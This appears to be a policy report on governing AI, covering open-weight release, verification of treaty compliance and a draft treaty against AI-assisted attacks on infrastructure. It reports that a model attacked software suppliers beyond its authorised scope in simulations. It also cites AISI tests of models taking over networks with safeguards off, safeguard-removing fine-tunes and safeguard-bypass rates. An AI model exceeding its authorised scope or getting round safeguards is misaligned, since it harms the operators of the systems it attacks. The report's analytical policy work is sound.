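Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs offline on a phone. A company selling hosted access might never have offered either service.

Users of an open model also depend less on a few suppliers. They can keep their data on their own computers, and the developer cannot change or withdraw their model. When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, foreign customers lost access within hours. A Canadian hospital running an open-weight model on its own servers would have kept its access.

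Open weights also let outsiders examine a model. Researchers have studied the safety of DeepSeek's R1 without needing the company's permission, and some of AISI's work requires access to weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can protect against millions more. A critic in the same article considers this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both points are plausible, but they matter mainly for the most capable models, and the cassava model would fall far below any sensible threshold for dangerous capabilities.

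### Are use-based rules the only ones left after release?

Some opponents of limits on open models argue that governments can regulate only how the models are used. AI-Radar, a technology website, says that licensing models or restricting open weights fails because released models spread at almost no cost, so the restrictions burden only companies that comply. It recommends that governments focus on uses and enforce the rules through app stores, cloud platforms, payment systems and insurers.

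Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, no regulator can reduce what their copies can do. How much use-based rules achieve then depends on whom authorities can still reach.

| Whom authorities can reach | What they can require | What they will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites | Removal of models that someone has altered for a prohibited use | Existing copies, private sharing and sites in other countries |
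| Cloud providers | Identity checks on large customers, and closure of accounts used for crime | People with their own hardware, and foreign providers |
| Companies and agencies that deploy a model | Compliance with use-based rules, backed by inspections and fines | Secret uses, and companies with no assets in the country |
| Individuals | Obedience to criminal law | Offenders whom police cannot identify or whose government protects them |

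Hosting sites can act most effectively against altered models. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, and people have published thousands of text models retrained to remove safeguards. A site can often identify an altered model's purpose from its description, whereas the original model has many possible uses. Removing an altered model will make it harder for casual users to find, though it will not stop a determined offender.

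Cloud providers matter for enforcement because few people own the hardware to run a model with a trillion parameters. A provider can find out who is renting a large cluster, although it may not know what the customer is doing with it. This check weakens as smaller models improve. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to fit on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less. A user may then no longer need a cloud provider.

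Companies that deploy models are the easiest to regulate, since they have addresses, customers and money. A hospital must obey the rules on medical software whether its model is open or closed. Henderson and Lemley cite a 2024 lawsuit in California, People v. Sol Ecom, that seeks civil penalties over the use of modified open models to make intimate images of people without their consent. The case relies on a state business law, not on any model's licence.

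These controls are probably adequate for much fraud and discrimination, where courts can punish offenders and compensate victims, but they would come too late against a pathogen.

The argument is also wrong that capability-based regulation ends when a model is released. A cloud provider's duty to check its customers could apply only to models that show dangerous skills in testing, which would be a capability-based rule for models that are already public. AI-Radar's own proposal would also limit capability by confining "hazardous dual-use functions" to licensed facilities. More importantly, governments can still regulate the next release, because attackers who want the newest abilities need new weights, which somebody has to decide to publish.

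American policy has mostly let developers decide whether to publish their models' weights. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, and according to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly did not cover open ones as of August. A treaty could take a middle course by requiring staged release for models above a capability threshold. The developer would first offer hosted access for a fixed period, perhaps six months, while outsiders tested the model and defenders fixed the flaws the model found. The developer could then publish the weights unless the tests had revealed a danger that nobody could contain after release. Users who need open models would have to wait, and the rule would achieve little unless China, where most of the leading open models come from, also applied it.

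## Checking compliance with limits on use and on development

If China did agree to a staged-release rule, other governments would still want to check that its developers followed it. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) quotes a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defense secretary, that one side should be able to detect any militarily significant violation by the other "in time to respond effectively". By this standard, verification does not have to catch every violation. How close governments can come to meeting it depends on what evidence a violation leaves for outsiders to find.

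### What an inspector could observe

A developer that trains a frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips for several months and a building with enough power and cooling to run them. It also needs many people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, and these lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. A government could hide the building from satellites by putting it underground or under water, but it would then need more contractors, any of whom might reveal the project.

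A prohibited use of a general-purpose model may leave no evidence except a log of requests and answers. If a police force runs a model on its own servers to compile files on protesters, the servers draw about the same power as they would if the model were summarising burglary reports, so power use does not distinguish the two. The log is the main evidence, and the police force can edit or delete it.

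| Rule | What outsiders might find | What the violator controls |
|---|---|---|
| No training above a set amount of computing | Chip purchases, buildings, power supply, staff | Training code and records of what the chips did |
| No publication of models with a dangerous capability | The published weights, which anyone can test | Results of tests before publication |
| No emotion recognition in schools | The product, its advertising, pupils who encounter it | Individual readings |
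| No secret files on protesters | Perhaps a purchase of location data, or a leaked file | Nearly everything else |
| No attack without human approval of the target | The weapon's exterior and the damage it does | Software settings and the operator's log |

### Declarations and chip counts

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that a developer used its chips as it declared, that the declared work complies with the rules, that the same data centres ran no other large jobs, and that no undeclared data centres exist. Anyone trying to cheat will look for the weakest check. For example, a government's perfect account of ten data centres shows very little if it also has an undeclared eleventh.

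| Method | What it detects | What it exposes | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Conflicts between a government's account and other evidence | Sites and chip numbers, and possibly models, data and code | Yes, but they prove little alone |
| Chip registers and counts | Chips that are missing or in the wrong place | Who owns computing power and where it is | Yes, given access, but nobody has tracked existing chips centrally |
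| Site inspections and cameras | Hidden rooms, tampering, chips leaving the building | The building's layout and anything else on the site | Yes, given access |
| Workload checks | Forbidden training presented as other work | Models, data and code, unless technology shields them | Only in pilots |
| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Whatever the employees know | Yes, but reliability is uncertain |
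| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that an insider knows about and reports | Whatever the insider passes on | Yes, but reliability is uncertain |

Declarations give inspectors specific claims to check. A data centre's location is also less sensitive than the models inside it, and the United States and the Soviet Union once told each other where their nuclear bases were.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a register of who owns each AI chip and where it is. Inspectors would visit the declared sites, ask to see a random sample of chips and install cameras to detect any being removed. Sampling works well when many chips are missing. If 500 of a site's 10,000 declared chips are missing, an inspector who asks to see 60 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of noticing, but the chance falls to about 6 per cent if only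 10 are missing.

Scher and Thiergart estimated that a register could start within a year. The difficult part would be finding the millions of AI chips that companies already own. New chips are easier to track, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check a chip's location without visiting it. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. Its owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. The weak point is the secret key that identifies the chip, because anyone who extracted it could answer from another device. Scher and Thiergart thought existing chips would probably not withstand a determined government, and that secure ones would take at least two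 years to develop.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

After inspectors have counted the chips, they still have to find out what the chips are used for. They could do this by rerunning part of the work. The developer would record its training run and save snapshots of the model along the way. Inspectors would pick random stretches of the run, repeat each one from the snapshot at its start, and check that the result roughly matches the next snapshot. They would then add up all the declared work and compare it with how much the chips could have done, estimated from power use.

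A small error in this sum could hide a prohibited training run. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose inspectors can account for 6.5 million of them. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the other 700,000 chip-hours are enough for about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the 10^24 limit in the draft treaty to halt frontier training. The chips may have been idle during those hours, but inspectors could confirm this only if the power readings were precise enough.

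Inspectors could instead monitor the connections between chips. Chips exchange huge amounts of data when they train a model together, but send out much less when they run a model to answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and links leaving the group that are too slow for efficient training. Inspectors could check this arrangement without seeing any code.

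Baker and colleagues also consider security features inside the chips, which could sign a record of everything the chips run. This would give inspectors the fullest view, but such features have not always proved secure. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security components. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Governments may resist even a reliable method of checking compliance if it reveals too much. Lamberth and Scharre cite Coe and Vaynman's argument that the transparency needed to reassure a rival may also show the rival where to attack. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* adds that trying to protect this information leaves more doubt about compliance.

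*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes reducing this conflict with a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. The developer's computers first produce a cryptographic commitment, a short string that does not reveal a file's contents but can later be used to prove that the file has not changed. The developer then loads the real files into the neutral centre, where computers check them against the commitment, run the agreed tests and release only the results.

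Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might need only months to design and install monitoring equipment outside the chips. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because accurate monitoring might require a device for every chip, or millions in total.

Verification technology is still at an early stage. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes a pilot system for repeating computations on a single rack of Nvidia chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster, which would give inspectors raw evidence of how the owner used the cluster. The method does not address undeclared clusters.

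### Interviews and whistleblowers

Governments could start using interviews and whistleblower programmes without waiting for new equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence, so that they can recognise a false one. Regular meetings with inspectors would make it harder to silence employees who wanted to report a false declaration. Scher and Thiergart also suggest guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers.

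Interviews can also help expose a violation when nobody intends to reveal anything, because employees who have agreed on a false story may contradict each other. Inspectors could protect unrelated secrets by keeping to an agreed list of questions.

Interviews and whistleblowers work best against projects that need many people. A government could confine a violation to a small, carefully chosen group, and AI that does more of the research would make such a group more productive. Harack and colleagues therefore doubt that a treaty could rely on these methods alone, but they value them as a parallel check that governments could set up quickly.

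### What past inspections caught and missed

Inspectors have generally been better at checking what governments declare than at finding what they hide. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five arms control and export control regimes. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, then investigated and found that Iran had broken its obligations.

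Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how the IAEA concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although every government involved either abandoned its weapons programme or was found out before it had a bomb. If inspectors under an AI treaty visited only registered data centres, they could likewise miss unregistered ones.

Insiders have not always promptly exposed violations that other checks missed. The Soviet biological weapons organisation Biopreparat began work in 1973, but Western intelligence agencies learned how large it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989. The Soviet case shows that a repressive government can keep tens of thousands of people quiet for years, although Baker and colleagues are right that a large workforce means more people who might reveal a violation.

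START I, a treaty that limited American and Soviet, later Russian, nuclear forces, gave inspectors close access. They stayed round the clock at certain sites and searched any vehicle large enough to carry a prohibited item. Its successor, New START, relied on periodic visits and exchanges of data. Russia halted those visits in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the limits, but they had lost much of their ability to check each other's compliance. Inspections of AI would also depend on the continued consent of the governments being inspected, though a government that withdrew its consent would at least give the others a warning.

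Chemical weapons inspectors were better able to establish that Syria had broken the rules than other governments were to stop it. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia's vetoes in the UN Security Council blocked stronger action. When the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, the OPCW considered the evidence "insufficiently substantiated" and did not open an official inspection. A forbidden use of AI may leave no evidence comparable to the casualties and residues of a chemical attack.

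AI inspectors may also have less time than nuclear inspectors had. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier development while computing power continues to grow. In that scenario, a secret project needs less and less time to catch up with the frozen frontier, so the other side has less time to respond after detecting it. A method that takes several years to expose cheating, as happened with Iran, could be too slow.

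### Why autonomy in weapons is a hard case

Nuclear inspectors once had to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. They did so by measuring neutrons from the warheads, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts. A radiation detector could not distinguish two drones that differ only in whether their software waits for a person to approve each strike.

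Inspecting all of a drone's software would expose military secrets, and inspectors might not understand what they saw. Mittelsteadt proposes letting inspectors see only the parts that control the use of force, which he calls verification zones. They would assume that AI might be present everywhere else. Every command to the weapon would have to pass through a short checkpoint program that accepts certain commands only from certain sources. It might accept coordinates from a navigation AI, but an order to fire only from the human operator.

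Inspectors could read the checkpoint's code and compute its hash, a string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the code. On a later visit, they would compute the hash again and compare the two. The hash reveals nothing useful about the code, so keeping it would not expose military secrets. But a lawful update would also change the hash, so inspectors would have to return after every update. An army could also load different software as soon as the inspectors left and restore the approved version before their next visit.

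Mittelsteadt suggests monitoring a drone continuously with a sensor that measures the faint electromagnetic radiation its electronics emit. In research on a similar idea, sensors detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. A military drone would be harder to monitor, because worn circuits, power lines and radar jamming can also change the signal.

Even a perfect checkpoint would show only that an order came from the operator's console. Software at the console could send the order itself, or the operator could approve each target within a second. Inspectors would have to examine the console too, and they would still need some way to judge whether a person had really made the decision.

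A simpler test is to look for AI chips inside the weapon. This might work for large, fast systems that need specialised hardware, but a small drone can run AI on an ordinary processor. The test would also miss a general-purpose model that ran in a distant data centre, chose targets and sent orders to the weapon by radio. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of work.

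### Watching for misuse through providers

For civilian uses, the company that hosts a model is often best placed to notice a violation. It can run an automatic classifier on requests and answers, review suspicious accounts and close them. It can also identify its customers, as banks do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud companies keep usage logs linked to verified identities.

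*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests comparing what customers say they do with the amount of computing they buy. For example, a bakery chain that rents 2,000 AI chips should have to explain why. This check protects privacy because it reveals little about the customer's work, but a front company could pass it by inventing a plausible business. Reading users' requests gives the provider much better evidence but reduces users' privacy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the comparison between computing providers and banks does not hold when customers use their own computers, because no intermediary sees what they do.

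Scher and Thiergart also recommend shared, anonymous channels for reporting incidents such as misuse and security breaches. These could work now and need not reveal much about a model. They would help governments notice patterns across companies, but only for incidents that somebody recognises and chooses to report. A high number of reports from one country may therefore reflect more misuse or more honest reporting.

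When providers monitor users for rare violations, even a very good classifier can flag far more innocent people than violators. Suppose a service has 1.2 billion users and one in a million, or 1,200 people, is violating a treaty. The classifier checks each user once, catches 99 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 1,188 violators and about 1.2 million innocent people, so only about one flagged user in 1,000 is a violator.

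A second stage of review would help greatly if its mistakes were independent of the classifier's. In the table, each further stage is assumed to confirm 95 per cent of the remaining violators and, wrongly, 1 per cent of the remaining innocent users.

| Stage | Violators still flagged | Innocent users still flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic classifier | 1,188 | About 1,200,000 | 0.1 per cent |
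| Second automatic check | 1,129 | About 12,000 | 9 per cent |
| Human review | 1,072 | About 120 | 90 per cent |

The second check also makes human review feasible. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per account, reviewing every account the classifier flags would take about 200,000 hours, or more than 100 people working for a year. After the second check, one or two people could do it. But the three stages together miss 128 violators, and any one of them might be the person planning an attack.

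It is optimistic to assume that each stage's mistakes are independent. A hired security tester and an intruder may make exactly the same requests, so a second program that reads those requests is likely to repeat the first program's mistake. The later stages need different evidence, such as the customer's identity or a contract with the power company whose network the customer is testing.

Providers can also monitor a smaller group. Suppose only 200,000 identified customers have access to a model's most dangerous functions, and one in 1,000 is a violator. The original classifier would flag 198 violators and about 200 innocent customers, so about half its flags would be correct before anyone reviewed them. It would not detect a violator using a legitimate customer's borrowed or stolen account.

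A treaty would have to specify when a flag has consequences. If providers had to suspend or report every user the classifier flagged, they would act against about 1.2 million innocent people to catch 1,188 violators. A more reasonable rule would require a report only after human review, with a faster route for threats to life.

Foreign inspectors would then have to check that the provider was monitoring its users. According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors must know about every running copy of the model, and every copy must have the agreed monitoring. Inspectors could rerun the classifier on a sample of requests in a jointly trusted data centre, but only if the model's weights never left sites the inspectors knew about. Scher and Thiergart estimated that securing weights this well would take one to five years. Nobody can track every running copy of an open-weight model. Provider monitoring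 also fails if the customer is a government that keeps its requests secret from the provider, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

### Is development verifiable and use not?

A large training project is easier to check than a secret use on a few computers, but whether governments can verify a limit does not depend simply on whether it applies to development or use. Harack and colleagues estimate that governments cannot yet verify detailed rules on either activity in data centres. They expect that in the future, what governments can verify will depend mainly on whether the activity takes place in a data centre or on a mobile device, because the same monitoring equipment could check both the training and the hosted use of a model.

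Researchers have also studied how to check limits on development more than limits on use. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) covers unauthorised training and data centres but leaves detecting unauthorised deployment to future work. Development limits may seem easier to check partly because of this imbalance, although the physical evidence that large training projects leave is a real advantage.

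Some uses are easier to check than any training run. If a company sells emotion-recognition software to schools, regulators can buy the product, and pupils and teachers can complain. Regulators can also test public image generators directly. However, Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider might recognise the testers, for example by their internet addresses, and behave well only for them. Testers can reduce this risk by using ordinary accounts, but they still could not find a system that was never public.

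A large-scale use of AI can go undetected. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that occupy thousands of chips for months. Suppose a government has a model with 100 billion parameters read 1,000 tokens of messages a day from each of 100 million people. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP a day. Fewer than 500 chips running continuously could do this if each performed 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A real system would be less efficient, but a government could still read an entire population's messages without using enough computing to attract inspectors looking for frontier training.

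Development can also be hard to detect. A developer might spread a training run over many small sites, and Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor clusters of about 5,000 chips or fewer. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their survey of ways to verify chip use, but Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Fine-tuning an open-weight model to remove its safeguards takes so little computing that none of these inspections would detect it.

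A ban on research would be harder still to verify, since a discovery can fit in a notebook. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors could make use of researchers' need for computing power to test their ideas and the small number of people currently able to advance the frontier. A government that recruited many of these people for a secret laboratory might attract attention, but it would not need to recruit them if AI systems could do the research.

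## Drafting a combined agreement: a worked example

A ban on research may be impossible to verify, but an agreement against one kind of harm could rely on whatever evidence that harm leaves. Attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, are a useful example because they call for rules on both use and capability. A rule on use is needed to distinguish a hired security tester from an intruder. Capability must also be regulated because a long blackout may kill people before the police identify the attacker.

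The five articles drafted below are only an illustration, and no government has proposed them.

### What existing rules already forbid

In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. The UN General Assembly then called on all its members to be guided by them. Under one norm, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its service to the public. Under others, states should not knowingly let attackers use their territory and should answer reasonable requests for help from a state whose infrastructure is under attack.

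The norms are voluntary. The infrastructure norm also covers only activity that violates a state's obligations under international law, so it adds little unless another rule already forbids the attack.

Several other rules may also prohibit cyberattacks on power supplies. The UN Charter bans the use of force, and a cyberattack that killed patients by cutting off a hospital's power would probably count as force. States also may not coerce each other in their internal affairs. In an armed conflict, forces may not attack civilian infrastructure, although a power station that supplies an army can become a lawful target.

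The law on spying is much less settled. No treaty bans peacetime spying in general. France considers that breaking into its computer systems can violate its sovereignty, while Britain has denied that international law contains a separate rule of this kind. By October 2026, only 37 states, fewer than one in five UN members, had published a position on how international law applies in cyberspace (Khotcholava, 2026, *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*).

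Governments now have a permanent UN forum for these questions, the Global Mechanism. It discussed both the norms and the law at its first full meeting in July 2026, which the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) summarises in *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. The forum works by consensus, so a binding text could stall there, as one did in the autonomous weapons talks. None of the existing rules limits who may release a model that can carry out an attack.

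### The test behind the trigger

The draft takes its capability trigger from the test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 1 December 2026. AISI built a simulated network called Zero Energy for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate areas for office staff, administrators and researchers. Each model started on a connected computer with no password for any of these areas, and had to gain administrative control of the research area without being told how.

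The table combines these results with AISI's earlier tests on The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network that AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over.

| Model | Network | Successful attempts | Median cost and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – |
| A later version of the same model | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | – |
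| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run | $429, 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run | $168, 15.4 hours |

Zorz (2026) lists the test's limits in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

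These conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. But AISI thinks better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

Zero Energy is also a company network, not a power station. AISI has a separate range, Cooling Tower, for industrial control systems. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the April version of Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower and got stuck on the ordinary office computers. AISI afterwards reported that the later version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, but that network was small and undefended. The evidence that models can attack physical infrastructure is therefore weaker than the evidence that they can take over a company's computers.

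Progress since April has still been very fast. AISI measures it by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

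### Article 1: use

> (a) Outside armed conflict, no state or person may disrupt a service listed in Annex A, or enter the computer systems of its operator or its operator's suppliers, by any means, including an AI system, without the consent of whoever runs those systems.
>
> (b) Paragraph (a) does not forbid a state from gathering intelligence from systems that do not control the service.
>
> (c) Anyone who accidentally exceeds the consent given under paragraph (a) shall stop and, within 24 hours, inform whoever runs the affected system.
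>
> (d) Each party shall make intentional breaches a crime.

Annex A would list electricity, water, hospitals, telecommunications and payment systems. A common list would prevent a government from declaring much of its economy critical after an intrusion.

The article covers attacks "by any means" because a victim can usually see that someone broke in, but may not be able to prove that the intruder used AI. The drawback is that this wording turns an AI agreement into a binding rule on cyberattacks in general, which governments have so far avoided.

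Paragraph (a) forbids entering a system as well as disrupting it. If it forbade only disruption, a state could plant software in a foreign power grid during peacetime and leave it there until a crisis. Paragraph (b) is a concession to intelligence agencies, whose governments would probably refuse to sign without it. For the same reason, wartime attacks remain under the law of armed conflict.

### Article 2: the capability trigger

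> (a) A developer that has trained a model using more than 10^25 FLOP shall submit it to a national testing institute before release, after every major change, and every three months.
>
> (b) The institute shall test the model with its safeguards off. The model becomes a listed model if it takes control of the reference network in at least one of ten attempts, each costing no more than $2,000, or if it passes a second test in Annex B.

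The compute threshold only decides which models need testing. Testing a model with ten attempts at the maximum price costs $20,000, a trivial sum for a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

The threshold of one success in ten attempts is low because an attacker can keep trying. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, ten attempts come to $1,680. A higher threshold would also miss too much. A model that succeeds a tenth of the time has about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts, but only a 7 per cent chance of at least three. The rule requires retesting because Mythos Preview doubled its success rate on The Last Ones without becoming a new product.

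The second test should use industrial control systems, which the first lacks. A second test also makes the trigger less dependent on one network. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models on real software and hardware, is less alarming than Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges and none in the top "Elite" category. If Article 2 had required an Elite success, it would not have listed GPT-6 Astra.

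A small water company may be no better defended than The Last Ones network, but the draft would not list a model that could beat only it. A lower trigger would protect the company better, though it would cover many more models, including ones whose weights may soon be public anyway.

### Article 3: transfer

> (a) No one may publish the weights of a listed model, or transfer them to another organisation, without a licence from the party with jurisdiction.
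>
> (b) A party may license publication only after Annex A operators have had hosted access for six months to find and fix flaws.
>
> (c) A provider may reduce a listed model's cyber safeguards for a customer only for tests on named systems whose operators have confirmed their consent.
>
> (d) No one may supply a listed model, or access to it, if they know or have been told that the recipient intends to breach Article 1.

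Hosted access stays legal because a provider can supervise it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got through, so a provider cannot rely on refusals alone. OpenAI also sets stricter limits on accounts it considers risky and monitors them more closely.

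Paragraph (b) delays publication but does not ban it. Six months is a guess at how long large operators need for urgent repairs, and many small operators would need longer. Paragraph (d) is a catch-all control that also applies to models sold domestically.

### Article 4: verification

> (a) An observer from another party shall attend each test, and the institutes shall publish the names of listed models.
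>
> (b) Providers shall keep records of access with reduced safeguards for two years.
>
> (c) A party whose Annex A services are attacked may ask another party to preserve and examine relevant records. A joint secretariat shall publish any failure to reply within ten days.

The draft limits inspection to the test and the provider's records, which can be checked. It does not require monitoring of every user, because that would flag far too many innocent people. An investigation starts from an actual attack, and the requesting state must specify the incident, so it cannot demand a rival's customer records in bulk. A government can still lie in its reply, but publishing missed deadlines puts pressure on it to respond.

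### Article 5: revision

> (a) A technical committee shall review the tests every four months. A change takes effect after 30 days unless a third of the parties object. (b) If anyone publishes a model that meets the trigger, the parties shall warn Annex A operators within seven days and help them defend themselves. The committee shall decide within 30 days whether to keep applying Article 3 to models of similar ability.

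Adding the first Novichok agents to the chemical weapons schedules took 19 months from proposal to effect. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 16-fold in that time. A test that took that long to update would be useless for most of the time it was in force.

Under the objection rule, neither the United States nor China could block a change alone, so either might refuse to join. Negotiators may therefore have to give both a veto over changes that add new duties, while still letting the committee replace an outdated test with an equally difficult one.

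Paragraph (b) allows controls to end as well as tighten. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, restricting closed models mostly burdens people who obey the law.

### Three cases

| Case | What catches it | What misses it | How the failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's authorised security test | Article 1(c), if the test strays into someone else's system | Article 3(c), which checks consent only at the start | The other company's logs, or a report from the tester |
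| A state intelligence operation | Article 1(a), if agents enter systems that control a service | Articles 2 and 3, if the state keeps its model secret | The victim finds the intruder, perhaps years later |
| An open-weight model that reaches the trigger months later | Articles 2 and 3, if the developer's country has joined | Every article before 5(b), if it has not | Anyone can download the model and test it |

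The bank's test is lawful under Article 1 because the bank has consented. It names the systems, the provider confirms this, and the tester gets a model with fewer restrictions. A problem arises if the model moves from the bank's payment system into the network of a software supplier, which has not consented.

This could happen without the tester intending it. In September 2026 AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI describes it as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both may be right, since a model can respect most limits more often and still break one kind more often. Under the draft, an accidental attack is not a crime, but the tester has to stop and tell the supplier. If the tester never notices, only the supplier's own monitoring will reveal the breach.

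The draft could also fail by being too strict. If confirming consent took weeks, testers might switch to open-weight models that nobody supervises. Providers would then see registered tests fall.

The draft handles the state operation worst. Suppose an intelligence agency uses a frontier model to break into a foreign electricity company. Article 1(b) allows the agency to read the managers' email, but if it goes on to enter the computers that control the grid, it breaks Article 1(a), even without damaging anything. The victim would not have to prove what the agency planned to do next, which improves on the 2015 norm.

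Proving who did it would be as hard as before. The agency may have trained its own model and never submitted it for testing. If it got the model from a domestic company, Article 3 requires a licence, but the agency's own government would issue it. A request for records under Article 4 would go to that government too. In 2024 US agencies reported that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently so they could disrupt those networks in a crisis. China denied involvement.

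AI may make such operations more common. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese state hackers had used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August. The company sells cyber services to the US government, so it has a financial interest in the threat being taken seriously, but in 2025 Anthropic also described an espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI.

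The third case may arise before any agreement exists. In September 2026, AISI was already testing GPT-6 Astra, which meets the trigger. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind on cyberattacks, an open-weight model should match Astra by about January to April 2027. If its developer's country had joined the agreement by then, the developer would have to submit the model for testing and wait for a licence. If not, only Article 5(b) would remain, and it can only help defenders.

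A model could also pass an honestly conducted test by chance. One that succeeds in 5 per cent of its attempts has about a 60 per cent chance of failing all ten test attempts. The developer could then lawfully publish the weights, and users could improve the model or try more often. Independent testers would probably discover the mistake within weeks, but nobody could recall the weights.

### Two published alternatives

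In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas favour a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties first and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. The CCW works similarly, and the ban on blinding lasers is one of its protocols. For AI, Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid. The main treaty would contain precise duties wherever states already agree, and would list the protocols still to be negotiated, with deadlines.

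Article 1 could go into such a treaty now, and the trigger and licences could go into a protocol. Countries that accept a ban on attacking power grids but not a limit on their developers could then join at once. Villalobos and Maas also suggest making access to other members' markets depend on compliance, an incentive that the five articles lack.

The protocol may come too late. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the UN climate convention, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after it. The best precedent is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which governments concluded about two and a half years after its parent convention. Even that delay is more than four times the longest current estimate of the open-weight lag on cyberattacks. For cyberattacks, the trigger should be in the first text, even if that means fewer countries sign it.

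Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty that would act earlier. It would apply to models above a compute threshold, which national AI safety institutes would set and revise. The institutes would test these models during development, and auditors would check the developers' security and management. If an institute found a model's risk unacceptable, the government would have to pause its development. The treaty would ideally cover military models too.

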